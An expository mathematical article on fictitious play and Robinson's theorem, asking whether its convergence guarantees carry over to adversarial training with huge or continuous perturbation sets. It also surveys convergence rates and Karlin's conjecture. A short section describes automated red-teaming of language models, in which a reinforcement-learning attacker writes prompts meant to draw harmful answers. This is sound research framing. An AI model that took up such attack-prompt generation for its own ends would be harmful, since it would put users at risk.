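# Fictitious play and adversarial training: does Robinson's convergence theorem cover large and continuous perturbation sets?

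## Fictitious play and adversarial training in outline

Fictitious play is a method for solving two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The players repeat the game many times, and in every round each picks the action that does best against the average of the opponent's past actions. Usually a computer runs both sides to find good strategies for both. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the method converges to the value of any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions.

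Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, such as an image classifier, harder to fool. An attacker alters the inputs to make the model err, and the trainer fits the model to the altered inputs. Researchers often describe this also as a zero-sum game, which raises the question of whether Robinson's theorem applies. Her theorem concerns finite tables of numbers, whereas an attacker who can shift every pixel of an image slightly has a continuum of options or, at best, an enormous finite set.

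### Zero-sum games

A finite zero-sum game is a payoff matrix $A$. The row player picks a row $i$ and the column player picks a column $j$ at the same time, and the column player pays the row player $a_{ij}$. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins if the coins match. Otherwise, the column player wins.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
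| Row shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Row shows tails | −1 | +1 |

A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. If the row player plays row $i$ with probability $x_i$ and the column player plays column $j$ with probability $y_j$, the expected payment is $\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}x_i y_j$. In matching pennies, either pure strategy loses every time to an opponent who foresees it, but choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected payoff of zero whatever the opponent does.

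In matching pennies, each player can guarantee an expected payoff of zero by mixing optimally, so the value of the game is zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value, a result known as the minimax theorem.

A best response is an action that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent strategy. It can always be a pure strategy, because the payoff of a mixture is only an average of the payoffs of its ingredients. Best responses also give a way of measuring how far a pair of mixed strategies is from a solution, the duality gap:

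$$\max_i \sum_j a_{ij}y_j \;-\; \min_j \sum_i a_{ij}x_i .$$

The first term is what the row player would earn by responding optimally to $y$, and the second is what the row player would earn if the column player responded optimally to $x$. The gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, so it is zero exactly at equilibrium. The value of the game lies between the two terms, so a gap of 0.1 places it within an interval of length 0.1.

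### The update rule

Let $x(t)$ and $y(t)$ be the frequencies with which the two players have used their actions in the first $t$ rounds. In round $t+1$ fictitious play selects

$$i_{t+1}\in\arg\max_i \sum_j a_{ij}\,y_j(t),\qquad j_{t+1}\in\arg\min_j \sum_i a_{ij}\,x_i(t),$$

and then updates the averages:

$$x(t+1)=\frac{t\,x(t)+e_{i_{t+1}}}{t+1},$$

where $e_i$ is the strategy of playing row $i$ for certain. The rule for $y$ is the same. Each new action carries weight $1/(t+1)$, so late rounds move the averages very little. A player needs to keep nothing except a count of the opponent's actions.

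Here are six rounds of matching pennies. The opening moves are arbitrary, and a player who is indifferent shows heads.

| Round | Row shows | Column shows | Row's share of heads so far | Column's share of heads so far | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | tails | tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | tails | heads | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | tails | heads | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
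| 5 | heads | heads | 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 6 | heads | heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In round 2 the row player, who wants to match, has seen only tails and so shows tails. The column player, who wants to differ, has seen only heads and also shows tails. By round 5 the column player has shown two heads and two tails, so the row player is indifferent and goes back to heads.

The players never stop switching actions. The row player shows heads from round 5 to round 11, tails from round 12 to round 22, and heads again from round 23 to round 37. The runs keep getting longer, but each one makes up a smaller fraction of the history, so the averages swing less and less. After 100 rounds the two players' shares of heads are 46% and 47%, and the gap is 0.14. After 1,000 rounds the shares are 51.8% and 49.5%, and the gap is 0.046. The gap does not fall in every round, and in round 7 it rises from 1/3 to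 4/7.

George W. Brown devised the procedure to compute solutions. In *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), a six-page report for the RAND Corporation, he presented several dynamical systems whose steady states solve a matrix game, including difference equations intended for digital computers. He published the method under the name "fictitious play" in 1951. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players update in turn, and that the simultaneous version above became standard only later.

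Fictitious play is appealing for computation because one can stop at any time and know how accurate the answer is. The lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* contain a three-by-three game with value 0.5. After 15 rounds, the best bounds found on the value are 0.385 and 0.5, and by round 91 the lower bound has risen to 0.484.

Fictitious play is a poor strategy against an actual opponent. The same notes include a game in which the row player receives $\sqrt2$ if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. The game's value is about 0.59. A column player who knows that the row player is using fictitious play can predict each move and leave the row player with nothing in every later round, even though the row player's frequencies converge to the optimal mixture. To obtain the value, the row player would have to draw at random from those frequencies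 instead of following the predictable sequence that produced them.

### Adversarial training as a game

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of a neural network and $L$ for a loss that is large when the network gets the label wrong. The symbols $x$ and $y$ no longer denote mixed strategies but an input and its correct label. The perturbation set $S$ contains the changes the attacker may make. A common choice lets the attacker shift every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation.

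For a deep network nobody has a formula for the inner maximum, so the standard approach is an approximate attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the perturbation set around $x$ and repeats

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big).$$

Each step computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the allowed set (the operation $\Pi$). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\varepsilon=0.3$. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they took 7 steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon=8$. The trainer then takes one gradient step on the weights, using the perturbed images in place of the originals,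 and moves on to the next batch.

In this game, a pure strategy for the defender is one complete set of network weights. A mixed strategy is a randomised classifier, which draws a network at random from a set each time an input arrives. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, distinguish this from an ordinary ensemble, in which the networks vote and the majority decides the output. With random draws, each network influences the output in proportion to its probability, even when most of the others disagree with it.

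The attacker has two quite different choices. One is to add a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found patterns that shifted no pixel by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale and still changed the predicted label of 93.3% of validation images for the network CaffeNet and 84.0% for ResNet-152.

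With universal perturbations the analogy to fictitious play is direct, and Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, wrote it out. Let $f_0,f_1,\dots$ be the classifiers so far, and let $D_\xi$ be the training set with the pattern $\xi$ added to every image. In round $n$ the attacker looks for the pattern that maximises the average loss over all past classifiers,

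$$\xi_n\in\arg\max_{\xi}\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\mathcal L(f_k,D_\xi),$$

and the defender looks for the classifier that minimises the average loss over all past perturbed training sets. At the end the defender draws one of the trained classifiers uniformly at random.

The other choice is a function that assigns a perturbation to each input. The attacker in the min-max objective above chooses such a function, since the maximum is inside the expectation. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) define the attacker's action the same way in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*.

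The set of such rules is vastly larger. With $K$ available perturbations and $N$ training inputs there are $K$ universal attacks but $K^N$ rules, so ten perturbations and a thousand images already give $10^{1000}$ pure strategies. Finding the best one is nevertheless no harder than before, because the payoff is a sum over inputs and the perturbation of one input appears in only one term. Against a randomised classifier $\mu$,

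$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\delta_i\in S}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

The attacker can search separately for each input and combine the results. Trying every perturbation on every input takes $KN$ loss evaluations for each classifier in the mixture, the same number as finding the best universal perturbation by exhaustive search. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that the attacker's problem also separates by input when the data distribution and perturbation set are continuous. They also showed that an attacker gains nothing by randomising against a fixed randomised classifier.

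The motivating example is small enough to solve by hand. Half of the data is at 0 with label −1. The other half has label +1 and is split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of +1/2. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every input, but no single attack does this to both. Both classifiers misclassify the outer points when they are moved to 0, but the point at 0 must move left for the first classifier to misclassify it and right for the second. The attack therefore produces an error rate of 1 if the attacker guesses the classifier correctly and 1/2 otherwise.

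This game is matching pennies with the payoffs shifted and rescaled. Its value is 3/4, and both sides reach it by choosing between their two options with equal probability. The six rounds in the table above carry over, except that every duality gap is divided by four.

A defender wants to reduce the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, but this error rate changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so trainers substitute a smooth loss such as cross-entropy. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that attacker and defender must optimise different objectives to keep guarantees about the error rate, which means the game is no longer zero-sum. Using the smooth loss as the payoff for both players keeps the game zero-sum, but any convergence result is then about that loss, and a small gap in loss need not mean a small gap in error rate.

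### Prompts as actions

Red-teaming a language model means searching for prompts that draw harmful answers out of it, and it can be set up as the same contest. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker writes a prompt, the defender writes a response, and a separate reward model gives the pair a score between −1 and 1. The defender tries to maximise this score and the attacker tries to minimise it. Prompts of bounded length form a finite set, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ prompts of twenty tokens. Text also does not allow the small continuous steps of PGD, so Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks.

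*MAGIC* (2026) treats red-teaming as a sequential game because the defender sees the prompt before answering. A pure strategy for the defender is then a rule that assigns a response to each prompt. In theory, the defender's best response, rather than the attacker's, now splits into one problem per prompt. In practice, the split is less clean than for an image attacker because one set of weights produces all the responses, so training that improves the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another.

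### What Robinson's theorem requires

Besides a zero-sum payoff, the theorem has four features that one has to check against these games.

Robinson's theorem requires both players to have finitely many actions. Digital images technically meet this requirement. Shifting each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 in either direction gives 17 options per number, or about $10^{3780}$ perturbations. But practitioners treat both pixels and weights as real numbers, and a guarantee that holds only in the limit may be of little use for a payoff matrix that large.

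Each player must find an exact best response in every round. PGD finds a perturbation with high loss but does not guarantee that it is the highest, and gradient descent on a deep network's weights likewise does not guarantee the lowest loss. At most, one can hope for an ε-best response, whose payoff is within ε of the best available. Here ε is a margin in payoff, not the pixel bound.

In fictitious play, the players choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's current choice. Robinson also allowed them to update in turn, provided that each still responds to the opponent's whole record. In ordinary adversarial training, however, the attacker responds only to the latest weights and the defender only to the latest perturbations, a procedure known as alternating best response.

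Finally, the conclusion of Robinson's theorem is about the average of the actions played. In matching pennies, the last action is always heads or tails, but the solution is to play each with probability one half. A developer who trains a network and releases the final weights releases only the last action. Averaging the weights of several networks would not fix this, because it produces one new network, whereas the average in the theorem is a random draw among the old ones.

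## What Robinson proved and where the proof needs finiteness

Robinson proved a conjecture that Brown had made about his own procedure. RAND had also posed a special case of the conjecture in its series of mathematical problems. The proof is a six-page induction on the size of the payoff matrix, so the steps that use finiteness are fairly easy to identify.

### Running totals

Robinson works with totals instead of averages. For an $m\times n$ payoff matrix $A$ with rows $A_{i\cdot}$ and columns $A_{\cdot j}$, she tracks a vector $U(t)$ with one entry per column and a vector $V(t)$ with one entry per row. Each round adds a row to $U$ and a column to $V$:

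$$U(t+1)=U(t)+A_{i\cdot},\qquad V(t+1)=V(t)+A_{\cdot j},\qquad\text{where } v_i(t)=\max V(t),\;\; u_j(t)=\min U(t).$$

Suppose both vectors start at zero. Then $v_i(t)$ is what the row player would have collected by playing row $i$ in all $t$ rounds against the column player's actual moves. Likewise $u_j(t)$ is what the column player would have paid by sticking to column $j$. The row with the largest total is a best response to the column player's average, so this is fictitious play in different notation. Robinson calls the pair $(U,V)$ a vector system and allows any starting vectors with $\min U(0)=\max V(0)$. Her theorem is that for every vector system

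$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\min U(t)}{t}=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\max V(t)}{t}=v,$$

where $v$ is the value of the game.

For play that starts from zero, these are the two terms of the duality gap, so they bracket the value at every stage:

$$\frac{\min U(t)}{t}\;\le\; v\;\le\;\frac{\max V(t')}{t'}\qquad\text{for all } t,t'\ge 1.$$

Here are the totals for the six rounds of matching pennies from before, with the entry for heads first.

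| Round | $V$ | $U$ | Lower bound on $v$ | Upper bound on $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) | −1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 |

Taking the two bounds from different rounds can help a lot. Round 2 gives a lower bound of 0 and round 4 gives an upper bound of 0, so after four rounds we know the value is 0, even though the duality gap in round 4 is 1/2. The row player's frequencies after round 2 and the column player's after round 4 together solve the game. In most games, however, the bounds never become equal.

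In adversarial training, if the attacker is the row player and the loss is the payoff, the upper bound is the loss that the best possible attack inflicts on a random draw from the classifiers trained so far. The bound is guaranteed only for the best possible attack, because a weaker attack gives a smaller loss, which may lie below the value of the game.

### The four lemmas

The duality gap after $t$ rounds is $(\max V(t)-\min U(t))/t$. We call the numerator the unscaled gap. The theorem follows if the unscaled gap grows more slowly than $t$.

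By Lemma 1, the limit inferior of the gap $(\max V(t)-\min U(t))/t$ is at least zero, whichever rows and columns the players choose. For play from zero, this follows immediately from the bracket, and other starting vectors only add a constant to the numerator.

Under simultaneous play the unscaled gap never decreases, a stronger statement that Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) point out in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*. If the players choose row $i$ and column $j$, then $\max V$ rises by at least $a_{ij}$ and $\min U$ by at most $a_{ij}$. In matching pennies the unscaled gap is 2 up to round 6, 4 in rounds 7 to 10, and 6 in rounds 11 to 28. It reaches 14 by round 100 and 46 by round 1,000. The duality gap shrinks only because the number of rounds grows faster than the unscaled gap.

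The other lemmas use the notion of eligibility to limit this growth. A row is eligible in a stretch of play if its total equals $\max V$ at some moment in the stretch, which means it was a best response at least once, whether or not the row player chose it. A column is eligible if its total equals $\min U$ at some moment in the stretch.

Lemma 2 concerns a stretch of $t$ rounds in which every row and every column is eligible. Let $a$ be the largest absolute value of any entry of $A$. The column with the highest total at the end of the stretch had the lowest total at some point during it. After that point, its total rose by at most $at$ and the minimum fell by at most $at$, so the entries of $U$ differ by at most $2at$ at the end of the stretch. The same bound holds for $V$.

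Lemma 3 turns this into a bound on the unscaled gap at the end of such a stretch:

$$\max V-\min U=(\max V-\min V)+(\max U-\min U)+(\min V-\max U)\le 4at.$$

The first two brackets are at most $2at$ each by Lemma 2, and the third is at most zero. For play from zero, the third bound holds because the row player's worst row earns at most the expected payoff when both players draw from their frequencies, and the column player's worst column loses at least that much. The bound in Lemma 3 is loose. In matching pennies, both rows tie after round 10 and both columns tie after round 16, so every row and column is eligible over those six rounds. Lemma 3 then bounds the unscaled gap by 24, but the actual gap is 6.

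Lemma 4 uses induction to handle stretches in which some row or column is never eligible. Let $\varepsilon$ be the target for the duality gap. Suppose that in every matrix left after deleting a row or column of $A$, the unscaled gap is below $\tfrac12\varepsilon t$ from some round $t^*$ onwards, whatever the starting vectors. Suppose also that row $k$ is never eligible during a stretch of $t^*$ rounds beginning after round $s$. The row player does not play row $k$ in that stretch, and deleting its entry from $V$ does not change any maximum, so the players are in effect playing the smaller game.

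One adjustment remains, because the totals at the start of the stretch need not satisfy $\min U=\max V$. Robinson adds the constant $\max V(s)-\min U(s)$ to every entry of $U$, which restores the condition without affecting anyone's choices. The assumption about smaller games then gives

$$\max V(s+t^*)-\min U(s+t^*)\;<\;\max V(s)-\min U(s)+\tfrac12\varepsilon t^* .$$

So the unscaled gap grows by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$ over the stretch. Robinson allows arbitrary starting vectors for this step because a stretch in the middle of a game rarely starts from zero. Matching pennies has such a stretch between the end of round 11 and the end of round 21. For those ten rounds heads is never a best response for the row player, who in effect has only the action tails, and the unscaled gap stays at 6.

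To finish, cut the $t$ rounds of play into blocks of length $t^*$, with any shorter remainder placed at the beginning. Look for the last block in which every row and column was eligible. By Lemma 3 the unscaled gap at the end of that block is at most $4at^*$, and each later block adds less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$. If there is no such block, the remainder contributes at most $2at^*$ and all the other blocks add less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$ each. Either way,

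$$\max V(t)-\min U(t)\;<\;4at^*+\tfrac12\varepsilon t,$$

which is at most $\varepsilon t$ once $t\ge 8at^*/\varepsilon$. The induction starts from a matrix with a single entry, where $U$ and $V$ are equal at all times and the gap is zero.

Robinson remarks that play in turn, which the same proof covers, seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) reworks the lemmas for players who respond to totals that are off by less than $a$, the largest payoff possible in a single round, and only the constants change. After $t$ rounds, however, this permits an error of only $a/t$ in the average payoff, which goes to zero as play continues.

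### Where finiteness enters

Robinson's induction removes one row or column at a time, so an $m\times n$ matrix reaches the base case, a single entry, after $m+n-2$ deletions. If the attacker can shift a pixel by any real number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, deleting any finite number of shifts still leaves infinitely many, so the induction never reaches the base case.

The proof needs finiteness a second time to choose $t^*$, which must work for all the smaller matrices at once. A finite matrix has at most $m+n$ of these, so one can take the longest of their waiting times. With infinitely many smaller games, the waiting times might be unbounded, and then no single $t^*$ works.

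Eligibility is also a problem for large finite sets. Barring ties, only one row is best at a time, so at most $t+1$ rows can be eligible in a stretch of $t$ rounds. Lemma 3 therefore cannot apply until a stretch is roughly as long as the list of actions. If an attacker has $10^{3780}$ perturbations, some of them are ineligible in every stretch that anyone could compute, so Lemma 3, which bounds the gap, is never used. The proof is still correct for such a game, but its argument requires more rounds than anyone could run.

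The proof also relies on finiteness in two less obvious ways. First, a finite matrix has a largest entry, so $a$ exists. With infinitely many classifiers, one would have to impose a bound separately, because cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the probability that the network gives to the correct label approaches zero. Second, a finite list of totals has a maximum. An infinite list may have only a supremum, in which case no best response exists.

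Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that a finite game has a value, but Robinson's Lemmas 2 to 4 use only the easy inequality that the highest payoff the row player can guarantee is no more than the lowest cap the column player can put on it. The lemmas show that the duality gap goes to zero, so they also prove the minimax theorem. An infinite game may have no value, meaning that these two guarantees differ by a fixed positive amount. The duality gap can never fall below that amount, so no version of fictitious play could close it. Any extension to infinite action sets therefore has to prove that the game has a value as well as prove convergence.

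Convergence may still hold for continuous perturbation sets, although Robinson's proof does not establish it. If small changes in the perturbation change the payoff only slightly, a finite set of representative perturbations nearly covers the full set. John Danskin extended the theorem to continuous payoffs on suitable sets.

### The rate hidden in the proof

Robinson did not state how fast fictitious play converges, but her last step contains an answer. Let $T(N,\varepsilon)$ be a number of rounds after which the duality gap is below $\varepsilon$ in every game with $m+n=N$ and entries of size at most $a$. In the proof $t^*$ is the waiting time for a game with one action fewer and a target of $\varepsilon/2$, and the full game needs $8a/\varepsilon$ times as long:

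$$T(N,\varepsilon)=\frac{8a}{\varepsilon}\;T\!\left(N-1,\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right),\qquad T(2,\varepsilon)=1.$$

Write $d=m+n-2$ for the number of deletions. Each deletion contributes a factor, and the target halves each time, so

$$T=\frac{8a}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{16a}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{32a}{\varepsilon}\cdots=\left(\frac{8a}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}2^{\,d(d-1)/2}.$$

Setting $T=t$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, apart from rounding the block lengths to whole numbers,

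$$\text{duality gap after } t \text{ rounds}\;\le\; 8a\cdot 2^{(d-1)/2}\; t^{-1/d}\;=\;O\!\left(t^{-1/(m+n-2)}\right).$$

Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*, credit this bound to Harold Shapiro, who published it in 1958, and give its hidden constant factor as $a\cdot2^{m+n}$. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, get the same exponent by unrolling Robinson's induction. Cloud and colleagues write out the steps but get a constant of only $8a$ because they omit the repeated halving of $\varepsilon$, which doesn't affect their exponent.

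The constant is exponential because the proof halves the target at every level, which is not the best split. Assigning a share $1-1/d$ of the target to the smaller games when $d$ deletions remain gives a constant of about $4ad$ by the same argument, but does not improve the exponent.

The main problem is the exponent. Halving the bound requires multiplying the number of rounds by $2^{m+n-2}$, which is 4 for a two-by-two game and 262,144 for a ten-by-ten game. In a ten-by-ten game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the duality gap can never exceed 2, but even with the better constant the bound does not drop below 2 until about $10^{28}$ rounds have passed.

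Fictitious play can converge much faster than this bound guarantees. In matching pennies, the formula with repeated halving allows a gap of 1.13 after 100 rounds, but the observed gap is 0.14. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) state in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the bound remains the best known for general games, and they construct games in which play converges very slowly.

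### What converges and what does not

Robinson's theorem is about averages, so it is compatible with a training run in which neither the attacker nor the defender ever settles on one action. With finitely many actions, a convergent sequence of actions must be constant from some round on. Berger notes that the limit is then an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the actions can converge only in games that have one.

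The theorem is also about payoffs, and a small gap in payoff can go with strategies that are nowhere near optimal. Brandt and colleagues give a three-by-three example, in which $\eta$ is a small positive number:

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | −1 | −η |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 0 | −η |
| $a_3$ | η | η | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose $a_3$. Suppose that $\eta=2^{-k}$ and both players start with $a_1$. In round 2 they switch to $a_2$, which has a total payoff of 1, compared with $\eta$ for $a_3$. While both keep playing $a_2$, its total stays at 1 and the total for $a_3$ rises by only $\eta$ per round, so neither player chooses $a_3$ in the first $2^k$ rounds. With $k=20$ that is more than a million rounds, although writing the game down takes only a few dozen bits.

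The duality gap in this example is $2/t$ throughout that period, much better than the general bound. With $k=10$, the gap is 0.002 after 1,000 rounds, yet neither player has used the only action in an optimal strategy. This matters little if the goal is just a low loss, since a player who sticks to $a_2$ gives up at most $\eta$ per round. But anyone using the frequencies to learn which attacks matter would be badly misled.

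Even in the limit, the frequencies need not approach any particular optimal strategy. When a game has several, Robinson's theorem implies that the frequencies get arbitrarily close to the set of optimal strategies, but they might keep moving around within it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that for some games they always do. The result is about one player's frequencies, and it has four conditions:

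- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy beats against everything the opponent can do.
- The player's set of optimal strategies has positive measure, so that it contains strategies whose probabilities one can all vary slightly without losing optimality.
- Every strategy in that set gives positive probability to every action.
- The player's frequencies start outside the set, which includes the usual case of starting with no history.

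Under these conditions the player's frequencies do not converge to any point, however the players break ties.

Moon's simplest example has two rows and three columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac14\\[2pt]0&1&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The game's value is 1/4. The column player's only optimal strategy is the third column, while the row player is optimal with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 on the first row. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with random tie-breaking, the frequency with which the row player chose the first row kept swinging between those two bounds.

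This happens because both rows gain 1/4 per round while the column player uses the third column, so whichever row was ahead stays ahead and the row player repeats it. That row's frequency rises through the whole optimal range and past its far end. Only then does another column become a better reply. The column player uses it for a while, the other row takes the lead, and the drift reverses. To lower a row's frequency from 3/4 to 1/4, the row player has to play the other row for twice as many rounds as have already passed, so each swing roughly triples the length of the game.

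That argument covers points inside the optimal set. For a point on its boundary, Moon counts the column player's deviations from the safe column. Convergence to a strategy that uses every row would require the row player to return to each row regularly. But the deviations never benefit all rows equally, so some row falls behind in proportion to the number of deviations so far and needs a proportionate number of new deviations to catch up. The number of deviations would then have to grow at a faster exponential rate than the number of rounds, which is impossible.

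If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is almost always unique and the theorem does not apply. Its conditions also imply that the opponent has an action with the same payoff against every action, like the third column here. In a game with universal perturbations, that action would be a classifier that ignores the image, so no perturbation could change its loss. The attacker would have to be so strong that the defender could do no better than this classifier. However, the conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary. Moon gives a three-by-four game whose optimal strategies form only a line segment. In simulations, some runs appear to settle near the segment's midpoint while others keep drifting along it.

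Whether the frequencies converge affects when to stop. A natural rule is to wait until they stop moving, but in games like Moon's they never do. A developer who simulates both players can use a better rule and stop when Robinson's upper and lower bounds on the game's value are close enough. These bounds converge to the value even if the frequencies don't settle, as long as the best responses used to compute them are exact.

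## How slowly fictitious play can converge in finite games

Robinson's bound of $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ gets worse as either player's number of actions grows. In matching pennies, the gap fell by a factor of about three between round 100 and round 1,000, roughly what a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ would give. In a 1959 textbook, the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at this rate in every finite zero-sum game. If he had been right, halving the gap would take about four times as many rounds in a game of any size.

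### Why the conjecture was plausible

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the rate involves a square root. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) computes the sequence of play when the loser pays the winner 1 and both players break ties in the same fixed order. Both play the first action once, the second three times, the third five times, the first again seven times, and so on. The first $s$ runs therefore take $1+3+\dots+(2s-1)=s^2$ rounds. Each cycle of three runs raises the highest cumulative payoff of any action by 2, so this payoff grows like $\sqrt t$, and the duality gap at the end of a cycle is $4/(3\sqrt t)$. The gap is 0.44 after 9 rounds and 0.0044 after 90,000.

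More generally, the unscaled gap rises only when a player switches actions, and each rise is bounded. Switches become rarer because the actions' totals drift apart, so another action takes longer to catch up. If the number of rounds between switches grows in proportion to the number of switches so far, the scaled gap shrinks at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$.

Other learning algorithms also gave reason to expect this rate. A player's regret is how much more the player would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight, and the unscaled gap equals the sum of the two players' regrets. Many algorithms keep regret to the order of $\sqrt t$ against any opponent. One of them, follow the perturbed leader, is fictitious play with random noise added to the totals before each choice. Fictitious play has no such guarantee because its moves are predictable. A proof of Karlin's conjecture would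 therefore have to use the fact that the opponent is also using fictitious play.

### Slow convergence through ties

Suppose a defender has $n$ classifiers and an attacker has $n$ attacks, and attack $i$ fools only classifier $i$. With the attacker as row player, the payoff matrix is the identity matrix, and the value of the game is $1/n$. In fictitious play, the attacker targets the classifier the defender has used most, and the defender uses the classifier the attacker has targeted least. These counts are whole numbers, so ties are common, and Robinson's theorem holds however the players break them.

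Daskalakis and Pan used this freedom to make play converge as slowly as they could, and reached a rate of $t^{-1/n}$. For two classifiers, this is Karlin's rate. For three, they built a slower sequence from the two-classifier sequence. Their construction starts with the following counts.

| After round | Attacks aimed at classifiers 1, 2, 3 | Uses of classifiers 1, 2, 3 | Unscaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
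| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 6, 2 | 2 |

In rounds 4 to 6 the attacker aims at classifier 3, which the defender has used most, while the defender switches to the other two until it has used all three equally often. By then the attacker has aimed at classifier 3 so often that the defender avoids it for the next six rounds. The attacker is now indifferent between the three classifiers, and the tie-breaking rule picks one of the first two. The players then in effect start a new two-classifier game, and any gap they build up in it adds to the existing one. After round 12 the attacker has aimed at all three classifiers equally often, and the cycle restarts.

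A cycle that starts with an unscaled gap of $G$ lasts a number of rounds proportional to $G$ and increases the gap by an amount proportional to $\sqrt G$. After $i$ cycles, the unscaled gap is therefore of order $i^2$ and the total number of rounds $t$ is of order $i^3$, so the duality gap is of order $1/i$, or $t^{-1/3}$. Putting this sequence inside a four-classifier game gives $t^{-1/4}$, and so on.

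This disproved what Daskalakis and Pan call Karlin's strong conjecture, which allows the players to break ties differently every time. It left open the weak version, in which they break ties by a fixed rule or at random. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking, on the identity matrix and on matrices with random entries, were consistent with Karlin's rate.

Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono then proved that the slow sequence depends on its unusual tie-breaking. They give each player a fixed order of preference among tied actions. In the classifier example, play then proceeds in phases. Each phase begins with attacker and defender both on some classifier $i$. The defender moves to another classifier $j$, and the attacker stays on $i$ until the defender has used $j$ often enough, then follows. Each phase adds at most a constant to the unscaled gap and lasts for at least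 about as many rounds as the size of that gap when the phase began. If the gap keeps rising, $s$ phases therefore take on the order of $s^2$ rounds. If it rises less often, the duality gap is even smaller.

The resulting $t^{-1/2}$ bound does not depend on $n$ and holds for every diagonal matrix with positive entries, so it covers attacks that do different amounts of damage. For the identity matrix, they also prove a lower bound of order $1/(n\sqrt t)$, so play cannot converge faster than Karlin's rate in that case. Their argument does not apply to the slow sequence, because there the defender switches between classifiers 1 and 2 while the attacker stays on 3, which a fixed order of preference rules out.

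Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, extended the $t^{-1/2}$ rate to weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions, under any shared tie-breaking rule, provided that both players start with the same strategy. By then it was reasonable to expect that Karlin's conjecture failed only when ties were broken in contrived ways.

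### Slow convergence without ties

The weak conjecture is also false. Wang constructed a ten-by-ten game in which fictitious play converges at a rate of $t^{-1/3}$ and no ties occur after the first round.

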